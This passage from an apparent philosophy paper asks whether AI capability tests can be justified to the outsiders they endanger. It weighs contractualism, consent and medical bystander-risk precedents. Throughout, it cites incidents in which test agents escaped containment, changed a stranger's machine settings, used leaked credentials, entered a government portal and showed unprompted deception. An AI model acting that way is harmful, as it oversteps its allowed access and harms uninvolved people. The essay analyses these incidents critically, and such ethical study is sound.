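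What the right requires also depends on how much care is reasonable. If a precaution is reasonable only when it costs less than the expected loss, the right requires the same precautions a consequentialist would, and adds only that the tester owes them to someone. Keating, in *Principles of risk imposition and the priority of avoiding harm*, argues for a higher standard. He points out that American safety regulations commonly demand more than efficient precaution, and defends them by arguing that avoiding harm has priority over providing benefits. By that standard too, the tester might have to pay for the $30,000 precaution.

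### Who decides

In December 2018, newspapers reported that residents of Chandler, Arizona, were slashing the tyres of self-driving cars that Google was testing on their streets. One car had nearly hit a ten-year-old boy. His father said that he did not want to be the company's "real-world mistake", and his mother complained that nobody had asked them whether they wanted to take part. In *Dominating Risk Impositions*, Maheshwari and Nyholm (2022) think that these parents were objecting to somebody else having the power to decide what risks they would bear, and that existing theories of risk miss this objection.

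Their explanation comes from republican political philosophy, particularly Philip Pettit's work. An enslaved man with a kind master may be able to do whatever he likes, but he isn't free, because the master could change his mind tomorrow. Pettit calls this *domination*. One party dominates another if it can interfere with the other's choices at will and with impunity, and the other has no control over how it uses that power. Maheshwari and Nyholm argue that imposing a risk is dominating when it makes people's safety depend on this kind of unchecked power, whether or not the risk ever turns into harm. The degree of domination depends on how good people's safeguards are and how easily they can get away.

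Outsiders to AI tests fit the description well. The clinic has no say in which tests take place and could avoid them only by closing its online bookings. Testers also have some impunity because outsiders don't find out. The Australian government learned only in September of the June intrusion into Medicare's portal.

Oversight, the natural remedy, does not always give outsiders a say. Arizona officials had approved the trials there, and companies had moved to the state from stricter ones such as California. Maheshwari and Nyholm count the people who approved the tests among those who shut the residents out. Similarly, AISI is a public body, but that gave the open-source maintainer no control over whether AISI's agents would write to them. Internal monitoring does not give outsiders control either. When OpenAI's alarm went off on June 27, OpenAI's own staff decided that the evaluation could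 continue.

An overseer would reduce domination only if it answered to the people at risk as well as to the testers, and could stop tests and penalise careless testers. Individual outsiders still wouldn't have a veto, but pedestrians have no veto over the speed limit either, and few people would say that drivers who obey it dominate them.

Suppose a good overseer of this kind approves a test on condition that the tester checks the connection, and the tester forgets. The tester was supervised and will be fined, so little domination remains, but the clinic still seems to have a grievance. By contrast, a tester whom nobody supervises has unchecked power over outsiders even if it takes every possible precaution. Maheshwari and Nyholm have a good complaint about how the world organises AI testing, but it doesn't separate careless tests from careful ones, and they present their account as an addition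 to the others. They also say that a dominating risk is likely to be impermissible whatever its benefits, which would condemn much careful and useful testing until somebody sets up a proper overseer.

In *Infliction of Precarity*, Al-Obaidi (2026) proposes a related tort claim for making someone persistently more vulnerable to harm. The clinic could hardly make this claim about a single test that lasted about a day, though it might have a case if such tests went on for years. The owner of the machine whose settings Claude Opus 4.6 changed already has a better case.

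### Risking and trying

Maheshwari has since argued that many writers on risk make the problem harder than it is. Because no harm occurred, they look for something else to explain the wrong, such as lost autonomy or unchecked power. But an ordinary person would say that it was wrong to pull the trigger because the housemate could have died. Maheshwari thinks this is basically correct, and that it is wrong to risk killing because killing is wrong, other things being equal. She builds on Parr and Slavny, who explain the wrongness of a risk by the particular features that make the harm itself wrong to inflict.

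She compares risking with trying. If killing someone is wrong, so is trying to kill them, for largely the same reasons, and those reasons still apply when the attempt fails. She also observes that the worse an act is, the worse it is to risk doing it, and says exceptions are hard to think of.

Risking harm is not a kind of attempt, because an attempt aims at harm, and none of the testers in 2026 aimed to hurt an outsider. Hurd would reject the comparison anyway, because she thinks a failed attempt wrongs nobody either. Her view implies that a gunman who misses has not wronged the person he shot at, which is hard to accept.

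Maheshwari avoids paralysis in much the same way as McCarthy. A risk of something wrong needs justifying, but the benefits of driving to work usually justify its risks. The comparison with trying doesn't establish how much benefit is enough, so anyone judging a test still needs something like McCarthy's scale.

It does add the risk of harmless intrusion, which a right against risks of *harm* leaves out. If it is wrong to enter a stranger's computer without permission, then it is also wrong, other things being equal, to risk an agent doing so. Suppose that each run of the invented test also has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending in a harmless intrusion. Over 1,000 runs, the chance of at least one intrusion is 63%, compared with 9.5% for a loss, so a tester who considers only losses overlooks the more likely of the two wrongs.

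### AISI, Anthropic and OpenAI

AISI knowingly left a connection open, Anthropic failed to check for one, and OpenAI's agents first got out through a flaw that OpenAI hadn't foreseen. These accounts differ in how well they separate the three cases. Maheshwari's explanation doesn't separate them at all, because all three testers risked the same kinds of wrong. Hansson's condition concerns the whole system of testing and depends little on what a particular tester knew.

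On McCarthy's scale, the cases differ only in the size of the risk. Other things being equal, the risk was greater in AISI's and Anthropic's tests, where connections were open, than in OpenAI's before the first escape. McCarthy's point about intentions doesn't distinguish AISI from Anthropic, since neither intended to endanger anyone.

The right to reasonable precautions does better. If OpenAI had taken sensible precautions before the first escape, it breached nobody's right against accidental harm, while AISI and Anthropic did breach it. It is harder to say whether AISI or Anthropic did worse. People usually think it is worse to take a risk knowingly than to overlook it, and on the domination account AISI's decision is the plainer exercise of power over outsiders. But AISI did at least consider the risk and had a reason for opening the connection, whereas Anthropic gained nothing from the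 gap it missed.

When OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on July 7, another escape was quite likely and would have needed little explanation. Reasonable precautions by then had to include more than blocking the weaknesses OpenAI already knew about.

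## Can the test be justified to each person exposed?

If outsiders have a right to reasonable precautions, the dental clinic can demand that a tester check the connection, but that right does not settle how much risk the clinic must bear for other people's benefit. McCarthy's scale weighs the burden on the clinic against the total benefit, whoever receives it. Contractualists, who follow the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon, reject adding up benefits across people in this way. They ask whether the tester could justify the test separately to each person exposed, including the clinic's owner and the open-source maintainer.

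In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), Scanlon held that an act is wrong if any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject would rule it out. Endörfer (2025) explains in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* that two rules determine what is reasonable. First, people may object to a principle only for personal reasons, such as its effect on their health or income, so they can't combine their complaints. Second, it is unreasonable to reject a principle because it burdens you if every alternative would burden someone else much more.

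In Scanlon's best-known example, Jones has had an accident in a television transmitter room and is getting extremely painful electric shocks. Rescuing him means interrupting a World Cup match for 15 minutes. No viewer's annoyance is nearly as bad as what Jones is suffering, so contractualists would rescue him however many millions are watching. A utilitarian who added up the annoyance would leave him there if enough people were watching.

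The tester doesn't need to know that the clinic exists. Contractualists consider *standpoints*, meaning the reasons anyone in a certain position would normally have. Running a server that an attack agent could reach is one such position. Since only people have complaints, suppose each organisation in the invented test has a single owner who would bear the whole $200,000 loss.

### Two ways to count a risk

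These rules are easy to apply when everybody knows what will happen, but contractualists disagree about how to apply them when the outcome is uncertain. They often use air travel as an example. Parts occasionally fall off planes and badly injure someone on the ground. The question is whether people who live under the flight paths but never fly can reasonably reject a principle that permits flying.

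*Ex ante* contractualists such as Johann Frick, Aaron James and Rahul Kumar discount each person's complaint by the probability of harm. On their view, flying is permissible because someone under a flight path can complain only about a tiny risk, while travellers would certainly lose something valuable if flying stopped.

*Ex post* contractualists reply that somebody will be hit. Sophia Reibetanz argued in 1998 that if we know a principle will affect someone in a certain way, that person's complaint should get its full weight even if we can't yet say who they are. Losing an arm is far worse than missing a holiday, so this view implies that flying is wrong, which most people find absurd. In *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (2018), Rüger defends an amended ex post view and notes that Scanlon once held the ex post view but gave it up, a change Scanlon credits to Frick.

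The name "ex post" is a little misleading. Endörfer stresses that it refers to the outcome people should expect, not the one they get. So under either version, a test that nobody could have justified beforehand doesn't become justifiable if the agents happen to harm no one.

Ex post contractualists need to say when harm is certain enough to count in full. Endörfer calls a harm *foreseeable* if each of *n* people faces a probability of roughly 1 in *n* of suffering it. The invented test exposes a million organisations, so the threshold is a 1 in a million risk to each. One test exposes each organisation to a tenth of the threshold risk, and 100 tests expose each to ten times the threshold.

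Endörfer also describes the threshold as a probability "near one" that at least one person is harmed, and seems to treat this as equivalent to the 1 in *n* standard, though it is stricter. Ten of the invented tests would meet the 1 in *n* standard, but the chance of harming at least one person would be only 63%, as with McCarthy's river. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 30 tests. A single test would meet neither standard, and 100 tests would meet both.

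Rüger thinks that below the threshold, ex post contractualists can still consider how likely it is that somebody suffers. Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, rejects the ex post view but works out how they could do this. They would take the complaint of whoever turns out worst off in each possible outcome and discount it by the chance that nobody is harmed. The table applies both methods to the invented test.

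| | One test | 10 tests | 100 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk to each organisation | 1 in 10 million | 1 in a million | 1 in 100,000 |
| Each owner's ex ante complaint | 2 cents | 20 cents | $2 |
| Chance of at least one hit | 9.5% | 63% | 99.995% |
| Worst-off owner's discounted ex post complaint | $19,000 | $126,000 | $200,000 |

Whether a complaint succeeds depends on what other people would lose if the tests stopped. Ex ante, almost any real benefit to somebody outweighs two cents, or even $2, so all 100 tests are permissible. Ex post, they are permissible only if stopping them would be about as bad for somebody as losing $200,000.

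The discounted ex post method is a poor guide to testing dangerous models because it treats the risk of rare disasters as trivial. Suppose instead that a test has a 1 in 10 million chance of hitting all million organisations at once, perhaps through software that they all install. The expected number of hits is still 0.1, but the worst-off owner now faces the same risk as everyone else, so the complaint drops from $19,000 to two cents. Steuwer raises this objection using the example of a gas that has a 1 in 40 million chance of killing every Californian.

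The ex ante figures have a weakness too, because the risk is worth two cents only to someone who cares just about average results. The clinic's owner may not think that way, since a $200,000 loss might close the clinic. Scharding (2021), in *Contractualism and risk preferences*, objects that people differ in how much risk they will accept, so some could reasonably reject the thresholds that ex ante contractualists set. At 1 in 10 million, a cautious owner might want ten cents instead of two, which changes little. Caution would matter more for an owner with a one in ten chance of losing the business. Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, proposes a compromise that counts both the harms people suffer and the risks they live under.

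### Who pays for the check?

A tester usually has options besides running a risky test and running none. One is the $5,000 check in the version of the example with a one in ten chance of an open environment. An expected-outcome consequentialist would require the check, but an ex ante contractualist, strangely, might not. If one researcher had to pay the $5,000 personally, no single owner's two-cent complaint could outweigh that, and contractualists don't allow a million owners to add their complaints together. The discounted ex post method requires the check because the worst-off owner's complaint, discounted by the 6.3% chance of a hit, is still more than $12,000.

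Ex ante contractualists can reply that testers are rarely lone researchers. If a government institute pays for the check, each taxpayer contributes a small fraction of a cent, so the clinic's two cents is the larger burden. Endörfer makes the same point about the cost of compensation. Yunmeng Cai, whom Endörfer quotes, offers the more general rule that people can reject a risk if a similar benefit was available at a lower risk. Surely the clinic can reject the risk of an unchecked connection. But the ex ante reasoning makes this depend on how many people share the cost of the check, and it would be odd if a lone researcher owed outsiders less care than a public institute does.

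### The company with the unlucky name

The table treats all million organisations alike, but one company shares the fictional target's name. That company has a one in ten chance of losing $200,000, so its ex ante complaint is $20,000. A tester who has never looked up the name can't tell which of the million companies it might belong to. Given what the tester knows, each company has a 1 in 10 million chance of being hit, and its ex ante complaint is two cents.

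Rüger argues that ignorance shouldn't have this effect. In Rüger's example, a villain has put 26 hostages in glass boxes and makes you choose where he shoots. If he shoots at the last box, he kills the person inside. If he shoots at the other 25, their thicker glass stops the bullets, but the splinters slightly disfigure everyone inside for life. You can see that Zeta is in the last box. Contractualists would save her, because nobody else stands to lose nearly as much.

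If the boxes are opaque instead, nobody knows who is in which box. Rüger puts death at 0, full health at 10 and life with the disfigurement at 9.5. Shooting at the last box gives every hostage an expected score of 9.62, compared with 9.52 for shooting at the others. Ex ante contractualists must therefore let the villain kill whoever is in the last box, even though the only change to the case is that you can't see who is in each box.

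Frick has a partial answer. He would permit a vaccine that is bound to fail some children if identifying them would be too expensive, because there are "justifiable limits" on the resources we must spend finding out. Looking up a company name takes a minute, so those limits don't excuse a tester who hasn't done it. Frick's answer doesn't help with the opaque boxes, where finding out is impossible.

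Steuwer proposes an ex ante view that deals with both cases. Suppose a dust cloud will kill the one Californian who has a certain genetic predisposition. Officials may think that each resident has a 1 in 40 million chance of dying, but one particular person is certain to die and can complain about that, even if nobody knows who they are. If a truly random roulette wheel picks the victim instead, each person has at most a tiny complaint beforehand. Steuwer calls the first victim *doomed* and the second *luckless*.

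"The company that shares the target's name" picks out one real company before the test begins, just as "the Californian with the predisposition" picks out one person. So on this view the company's complaint is worth $20,000 whatever the tester knows. The clinic, which an agent might or might not find, is more like the people under the wheel. But this distinction depends on there being genuine chance in the world, and Rüger doubts that there is. If an agent's behaviour is in principle fully predictable, everyone it hits was always going to be hit.

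### One test or a hundred?

A tester accused of carelessness will naturally want to discuss only that test. This makes a big difference on Endörfer's threshold, because harm is foreseeable from 100 tests but not from one.

Steuwer thinks this is a flaw in the ex post view. Suppose polluted water will make every Californian lose a little finger unless the authorities add a chemical that exposes each resident to a 1 in 40 million risk of death. Santa Barbara County has about 450,000 residents, so the chance that anyone there dies is just over 1%, and ex post contractualists could permit the county to add the chemical. They could permit every other small district to do the same. But if the state government decided for everybody, a death would be likely, and ex post contractualists would have to forbid adding the chemical. Each resident faces the same risk either way, so it is hard to identify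 anyone whom the state would wrong but the counties would not.

A good reply is that Scanlon's test applies to principles, and a principle that lets one county use the chemical lets them all use it. Similarly, Endörfer defines a harm as foreseeable if it is the expected result of permitting a *type* of conduct. A principle that lets one tester run attack agents on an unchecked connection lets every other tester in the same position do so, and some of those agents will foreseeably hit somebody. Dividing 100 tests among 100 laboratories doesn't change this. So someone judging a test should ask what general permission the tester was relying on and how often others would use it.

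Kirkpatrick (2017), in *Permissibility and the Aggregation of Risks*, gives a reason independent of contractualism to look beyond the single test. Acts that are permissible separately may not be permissible together. For example, someone might be free to do either of two harmless acts but break a promise by doing both. So a tester that has defended each of its 100 tests separately still has to defend running all of them.

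Judging whole practices raises a problem, however, because almost any practice harms somebody if it goes on long enough. Suppose better containment made the invented test a thousand times safer. If the industry ran 100,000 such tests, it could still expect ten hits. Ex post contractualists would then have to forbid careful testing as well, unless they can point to benefits of a similar size or, as Endörfer prefers, to compensation.

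On the ex post view, it is also hard to identify a victim when no harm follows. Suppose that 100 careless tests, by extraordinary luck, harm nobody. An ex post contractualist can say that the programme was unjustifiable because of the complaint of "whoever ends up worst off", but nobody ended up in that position. Steuwer describes this complainant as a compound of different individuals in different possible worlds. On the ex ante view, the clinic's owner has a complaint of her own, but a very small one.

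Frick requires that each step be justifiable to each person when it is taken, so a tester can't justify a programme only once, at the start. A scheme that picks people by lot for painful medical experiments might be in everyone's interest before the draw, but afterwards the experimenters can't justify the experiment to the people they picked. Similarly, a tester who gets an alarm can no longer rely on the odds from before the test. AISI stopped every run within an hour of its alert, but OpenAI carried on after its June 27 alert, and that decision needed its own justification.

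### Tests that protect the people they endanger

Testers can argue that a test can make the clinic safer, which is a better defence than pointing to small numbers. AISI says it exists to find dangerous behaviour so that people can deal with it "before more capable models are widely deployed". If that is right, an AI test is more like a vaccine, which can benefit the people it puts at risk, than a plane flying over people who never fly.

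Frick imagines a virus that will kill a million children. One vaccine would save them all but paralyse one of each child's legs. Another would give each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death. For each child, anyone who cared only about that child would choose the second vaccine. Frick concludes that using it is justifiable to every child, although about a thousand will die.

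The argument might go as follows for the clinic, again with invented figures. If a developer released its model untested, criminals would use it to attack 100 of the million organisations, costing each $200,000. One test leads to safeguards that reduce the number to 90. Each owner's expected loss from crime falls from $20 to $18, and the test costs each owner two cents, so everyone is $1.98 better off in expectation.

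An ex post contractualist can agree. The test prevents ten losses and is expected to cause a tenth of one. When the most serious complaints on each side are equally strong, Scanlon allows the number of people with such complaints to settle the matter. Endörfer uses this argument to explain why ambulances may speed even though they sometimes kill pedestrians, provided that more people would die if ambulances kept to the limit.

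The argument is strongest for the first test. If the next 99 reveal nothing new, the programme can be expected to cause ten losses in order to prevent ten, so the argument justifies each test only if somebody learns something from it.

It also has to be something they couldn't have learned from a safer test. An ambulance may run a red light for an emergency but not, as Endörfer says, to deliver medicine for a cold. So Anthropic can't use this defence for its unchecked connection. AISI can at least appeal to realism, but a narrower connection would still have let its agents download the tools they needed.

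AISI had planned to compare networks, but it learned much more than that. It said it had never seen the risks of autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting. Järviniemi and colleagues later saw similar behaviour in simulations, where no real maintainer was at risk. This weakens the defence that a sealed test would have missed the behaviour, although nobody was looking for it. A tester also can't justify exposing people by pointing to a discovery it had no reason to expect.

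Realism may still have some value, since a model that suspects it is in a simulation may behave differently. A tester who gives this as a justification should be able to say what they expect to learn from the open connection.

Contractualists don't object to profit, but they count its benefits person by person. A company can't weigh its total revenue against one maintainer's complaint, just as the football viewers can't add up their annoyance against Jones. A harder problem for the defence is that the $1.98 gain depends on the model going on sale anyway, and the developer could choose not to sell it. If the developer neither tested nor released the model, each owner would avoid both the two-cent risk from the test and the remaining $18 risk from crime.

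Barry and Cullity (2021) ask whether someone who imposes an excessive risk can make their conduct as a whole permissible by also reducing risk by the same amount, as people try to do when they offset their carbon emissions. They answer "sometimes Yes, sometimes No". A developer seems to have a weak claim to such an offset, since it plans to create the danger it reduces. It could reply that competitors will release similar models regardless, which is a fair point if it shares what it learns with them. AISI doesn't sell models, so it can more easily treat their release as something that will happen anyway.

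Finally, the people exposed have to be the people protected, and their protection has to be in proportion to their risk. In the invented figures, every owner bears the same risk and gets the same benefit. But the company with the unlucky name gets the same $2 benefit as everyone else while bearing a risk worth $20,000. A justification that satisfies the clinic's owner is far from enough for this company, and contractualists won't let a million small gains to others make up the difference. The tester could have avoided the problem by choosing a name that no real company uses.

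### Being left out of account

All these complaints concern what a test might do to people. Kumar calls these considerations *instrumental* and contrasts them with *intrinsic* ones, which concern what it means to permit a type of conduct, apart from its consequences. Endörfer mentions conduct that is discriminatory, stigmatising, unfair or threatening to autonomy. Suppose a principle let anyone point a revolver with five of its six chambers loaded at a stranger's legs and pull the trigger, as long as they paid in full for any injury. Both kinds of contractualist would reject it, however large the payment.

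A careless test gives outsiders a complaint of this kind. A principle that let testers run attack agents without spending a few minutes on a check would let them treat outsiders' safety as something they need not consider. The clinic's owner can object to that whether the risk to her is valued at two cents or $20,000. This fits Kumar's account of wronging, as Rowe reports it.

It also explains how she can have a complaint when nothing happens. Suppose an employer throws away a job application unread because of the applicant's surname, and it turns out the company had cancelled the job that morning. The applicant lost nothing, but the employer still wronged her. Similarly, a tester who starts the run without considering the clinic has already treated its owner as if she didn't matter. She has that complaint even if the agent never finds her server, and she has a second one if it deletes her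 records.

Placani's similar argument from dignity required her to show that disrespect harms people, but a contractualist doesn't have to call it a harm. Bowen's other objection, that endangering people is disrespectful only because we already have a duty not to do it, is harder to avoid. Someone who makes toast without thinking of the neighbours doesn't insult them, because that person had no duty to do more. So the charge of disregard does depend on the tester having owed some precaution. Cai's rule can supply one, because the check would have lowered the risk without reducing the test's benefits.

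The intrinsic complaint against the 2026 testers is weaker than it may seem, because Anthropic and AISI had both given some thought to outsiders' safety, though Anthropic never confirmed that its environment was closed and AISI relied on an outdated judgement. OpenAI would probably have found it harder, on the day it restarted its hacking tests, to justify them to someone whose server its agents might reach next.

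## Did outsiders consent, or could they have?

The owner of the dental clinic might accept that a careful test is justifiable and still point out that nobody asked her. If she had agreed, most of her complaints would disappear. This is the idea behind an old legal maxim, *volenti non fit injuria*, which Placani translates as "to those who are willing no injury is done". None of the outsiders in the 2026 incidents had expressly agreed to anything. A tester might still argue that they consented indirectly, that they would have consented if asked, or that somebody with authority consented for them.

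Consent is valid only if the person can understand the decision, knows roughly what they are agreeing to and what could go wrong, and agrees freely, without threats or deception. They must also have the authority to decide, since you can't give a stranger permission to use your neighbour's house. Consent also covers only what the person agreed to, so a patient who agrees to a knee operation hasn't agreed to have her tonsils removed.

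One reason to ask outsiders for consent is to protect them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* traces this reason to Mill's idea that people usually judge their own good better than anyone else does, and care about it more. The entry also questions whether this explains why a doctor should respect a choice that clearly damages the patient's health. The other reason is that some decisions belong to a person whether or not she makes them well. If protection were the only reason, a tester who knew enough about the clinic's interests wouldn't need to ask.

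Consent also makes the test partly the outsider's own project. The philosopher Hans Jonas argued in 1969 that the best research subjects are people who make the purpose of the research their own. If the clinic's owner lets a tester's agents attack her server, perhaps because she wants to know its weaknesses, the danger is part of a project she shares with the tester. She can ask questions, set conditions and pull out. If the booking system crashes, she has had bad luck in a project she joined.

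She hasn't agreed to carelessness, and some risks may be unacceptable even if she agrees to them. Segal and Wendler (2024), in *The Normative Power of Consent and Limits on Research Risks*, note that research regulations set no ceiling on the risks a consenting adult may take, yet most review committees treat some risks as too high. Commentators who defend such limits most often appeal to public trust. Segal and Wendler look for a reason that would hold even if the public never found out about the risks.

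### Hiring someone to break in

Companies often consent to attacks on their own computers. In a penetration test, a company pays security specialists to break into its systems and report what they find. They first agree in writing which machines the specialists may attack, how and on which dates, and whom to call if something goes wrong. Without that agreement, running the same commands would be a crime in most countries. Some organisations also run bug bounty programmes, which invite anyone to look for flaws and offer rewards for reporting them, but commonly forbid copying customers' data or tricking staff.

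Even professional security testers sometimes get consent from the wrong party. In September 2019, police in Dallas County, Iowa, arrested two employees of the security firm Coalfire inside the county courthouse at night. The state's court administration had hired the firm to test courthouse security, and the men had a letter to prove it. But the county owned the building, and the sheriff said the state had no right to authorise a break-in there. The men spent the night in jail, and prosecutors did not drop the charges until the following January.

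This problem was worse in Anthropic's tests. Anthropic and Irregular could agree that Claude should attack a fictional company, but neither could authorise an attack on the real company with the same name.

Testers can't get express consent from outsiders whom nobody can identify beforehand. They can't contact a million organisations, and most would not reply. But they can find a few organisations that are willing to be attacked and restrict the agents to those organisations' systems. This weakens the argument that a realistic test needs the open internet, because a consenting company's live network is as real as any other.

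### Does going online count as agreeing?

People can consent without saying so. John Locke thought that anyone who merely travels on a country's roads tacitly agrees to obey its laws. A tester might similarly say that anyone who connects a server to the public internet knows strangers will probe it and has accepted that.

In 1976, A. John Simmons set out when silence counts as consent. In his example, the chairman of a company's board announces a compulsory meeting for Tuesday and asks if there are any objections. Nobody speaks, so everyone has agreed. This works because the members know he is asking, have time and an easy way to object, and won't suffer badly if they do. The clinic's owner met none of these conditions, since she didn't know about the test and could refuse only by closing her online bookings.

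The tester also confuses expecting something with agreeing to it. Someone who walks home through a rough part of town may expect to be mugged eventually, but she hasn't given anyone permission to mug her.

Still, anyone who puts up a public website invites strangers to read it, just as a shopkeeper who opens a shop invites them to look round. When Anthropic's research model scanned thousands of machines, much of what it did may have resembled the ordinary requests that public servers are set up to answer. Logging in with a leaked password is different, because the owner never invited strangers to log in that way.

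The security firms that ran the malicious package from PyPI come closest to having consented, since they were looking for hostile code. But the firm whose credentials the model used had agreed only to run the code, not to give its author further access to the firm's systems.

### What outsiders would have said

If outsiders didn't consent, perhaps it is enough that they would have. Placani uses "consent" to include whatever a reasonable person in the same circumstances would accept. Hospitals rely on a similar idea when they treat an unconscious patient after a car crash.

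The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected in 1973 that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all". Suppose you would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday, but on Tuesday you learn that it is valuable. Nobody can make you sell it for $100 on Wednesday just because you would have agreed on Monday. The fact that people would have accepted an arrangement may show that it was sensible, but it doesn't bind them as a promise would. Hypothetical consent therefore adds little to asking whether anyone could reasonably reject an AI test.

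The unconscious patient is a special case because the doctor can't ask, can't safely wait, and is acting for the patient's good. A tester can't ask everyone either, but most hacking tests can wait a few days, and outsiders are seldom the main beneficiaries.

Asking what outsiders would have said is more useful for ruling tests out than for justifying them. The clinic's owner might well accept a careful test that leaves her safer overall, but she would be very unlikely to accept an unchecked connection. A tester who expects most outsiders to object to part of a test has a strong reason to remove that part.

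### A veto for everyone

On a stricter view, exposing people to risk without their actual consent always wrongs them. This view has a precedent in medical research, where volunteers are asked to consent even to minor risks. In *Why Engage Communities in Biomedical Research?* (2026), Robert Steel of the US National Institutes of Health discusses an argument from the bioethicist Holly Fernandez Lynch. (He is not the Steel who wrote about Ann and Bob.) Volunteers in a study can refuse its risks but bystanders can't, and American regulations set no specific limit on the risks that a study may impose on bystanders. Since the two groups are moral equals, it is natural to think that bystanders should be able to refuse as well.

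Volunteers have the right to refuse to join a study, however valuable it is, and to leave at any time. Robert Steel points out that if bystanders had the same right, any one of them could stop a study by refusing or by changing their mind halfway through. Nearly every study affects some bystanders, even if it only makes parking harder for them. In the invented test, each of the million organisations would have a veto. McCarthy's solution to the paralysis problem wouldn't work here, because he lets benefits outweigh a right, and a veto holds however large the benefits are.

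Vetoes can also conflict. Robert Steel imagines having to choose between driving somewhere, which slightly endangers a pedestrian, and staying at home, which slightly raises the chance that his floor will collapse on the neighbour downstairs. If the pedestrian and the neighbour both say no, he may do neither. A developer could be in the same position if it suspected a dangerous flaw in a model that hospitals already relied on, because testing the model, leaving it alone and withdrawing it would each put somebody at risk.

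A defender of the strict view could say that the developer must then wrong someone and should choose the lesser wrong. But this is very close to McCarthy's position that there is a reason against every exposure, and that consent is one of several things that can make an exposure permissible.

The veto objection is convincing about risk, but it doesn't apply to everything a test can do to people. Every owner can have a veto over the use of their own servers, because a tester can respect all the vetoes at once by staying out. Everyone can also have the right to refuse to take part in an experiment, because the researchers can look for other volunteers. So the strict view is right about deliberately entering other people's systems and experimenting on people, but wrong about the background risk that something will go wrong.

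### Consent through the law

No single pedestrian can forbid someone to drive past, but Robert Steel thinks the community as a whole should decide how people may drive. In a democracy, it does so by making laws. He concludes that researchers who obey the laws of a legitimate state already have the community's permission, so they don't need to hold public meetings to ask for it. A state can be legitimate without being perfect. If every failure to represent a marginal group cancelled a state's authority, no government could set speed limits or food safety rules.

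This argument counts against the testers in cases of intrusion. Britain, the United States and many other countries have made it a crime to enter a computer without authorisation. A tester whose agent strays may not be guilty of that crime, because it usually depends on what the person responsible knew or intended. Even so, voters have hardly permitted such entries.

The law sets far fewer rules on how tightly a tester must contain an agent. On Robert Steel's account, a tester who breaks no rule has whatever permission is needed. That is plausible for clinical trials, which legislators and regulators have argued about for decades. It is much less plausible for AI testing, because most legislators had never heard of it and the people exposed couldn't complain about risks they didn't know about. Chung and Schiff (2025), in *AI and the Social Contract*, assess government use of AI by the standards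 of explicit, tacit and hypothetical consent, and find too little public participation and accountability. Testing happens further from public view, so it is unlikely to have more of either.

If obeying the law is what gives a researcher the community's permission, a public body such as AISI has no more permission to expose people to risk than a company that obeys the law. This holds even though voters can remove the government that runs AISI and can't remove the board of OpenAI. AISI would have an advantage if Parliament or an independent regulator had decided what risks its tests might impose on the public. But staff designing an evaluation decided to leave the connection open.

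Even an explicit vote in Parliament could give consent only on behalf of people in Britain, and an agent on the open internet can just as easily reach a maintainer in Brazil. American voters likewise had no authority to let OpenAI's agent into an Australian government portal. A government institute therefore has at most a little more authority than a company over people in its own country, and no more over people elsewhere.

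Robert Steel compares communities that no legitimate government represents to an unconscious patient without family. Doctors may treat such a patient if delay would do harm and the decision doesn't depend much on the patient's values. Steel's example is research into cheap reflective coatings that keep houses cool, since almost everyone wants to avoid heatstroke. He thinks researchers should hold back if they are genuinely unsure whether a proper democratic process would approve. Foreign outsiders to an AI test are in a somewhat similar position, but letting attack agents loose near their computers is very different from testing a reflective coating, and a tester could hardly be confident that they would vote for it.

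### How medicine treats bystanders

Medical researchers have dealt with this problem for longer. In 2005, the bioethicist Jonathan Kimmelman drew attention to "bystander risks", the risks a study imposes on people who aren't taking part. *Beyond Human Subjects* (Kimmelman 2012) gives the example of gene therapy trials that use modified viruses. Volunteers can shed the virus, and a nurse who pricks herself with a needle might test positive for HIV for the rest of her life without having it. Twenty years of such trials had produced no major incident of harm to bystanders, though the viruses had sometimes reached workers.

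Kimmelman thinks research rules overlook bystanders because the rules treat a study as a private agreement between an investigator and a volunteer, overseen by a review board. He reports an argument that researchers should at least inform bystanders if the risk is more than minimal and they know who the bystanders are. Researchers need consent to expose someone to a toxic substance on purpose, and it isn't clear why they shouldn't also need it when they only foresee the exposure. AI testers don't expose outsiders to risk on purpose, and may not even foresee it.

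The philosopher Daniel Hausman agreed that bystanders need protection but doubted that review boards should provide it. His *Third-Party Risks in Research* (2007) describes a University of Wisconsin board that had to consider a plan to transplant a monkey's liver into a dying man. The patient had little to lose, but the operation might have introduced a new infectious disease into the human population. The board limited its review to the patient's interests only after hearing that others had been alerted to the wider danger.

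Hausman bases his conditions on the fact that researchers often can't get bystanders' consent. He argues that without that protection, bystanders presumably need stricter protections of other kinds. He also thinks people at risk should have some say, which requires general rules from representative institutions. A review board can't make such rules, and it reviews only research on human subjects, although work on plants or nanotechnology can endanger people too. AI tests are another example. Formally, AISI was comparing two computer networks, so a board that protects human subjects would have had no obvious reason to review the test.

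An expert panel set more definite conditions for a proposed trial of the Zika virus. In 2016, scientists wanted to infect healthy American volunteers to speed up work on a vaccine. Most adults barely notice the infection, but in pregnancy it can cause severe brain damage in the baby, and volunteers might have passed it on through sex or mosquito bites. The panel, set up for the trial's potential funders, told NIH in 2017 that researchers had to reduce the risk to bystanders to "near-zero", because bystanders generally couldn't know about it, protect themselves or consent. Researchers could, for example, keep volunteers in hospital until they tested negative, or run the trial somewhere without the mosquitoes that carry the virus.

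The panel judged the trial premature, partly because other vaccine studies might make it unnecessary and partly because nobody knew how long volunteers would stay infectious, with upper estimates of six months. Palacios and Shah explain in *When could human challenge trials be deployed to combat emerging infectious diseases?* (2019) that later research lowered the figure to about 30 days and that other vaccine trials ran into trouble. They thought a trial could by then be very valuable if it had independent review and a plan to protect bystanders. No bystander had consented in the meantime, but researchers now knew how long they would have to keep the volunteers isolated.

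Members of the panel took up the general problem in *Science*, where Shah, Kimmelman and colleagues (2018) argue in *Bystander risk social value and ethics of human research* that existing regulation deals with it poorly. UW Medicine's *Clinical trials' ethical liability*, an account from the lead author's university, describes their proposal. Funding agencies would look for studies that pose a substantial risk to bystanders who can't protect themselves, and that have contentious risks and a social value that depends heavily on circumstances. They would send these studies to a small group drawn from a national pool of reviewers, which would publish its opinion. Seema Shah complained that under the existing system "no one is on the hook" for bystanders. No one was responsible for outsiders to AI tests either, at least until something went wrong.

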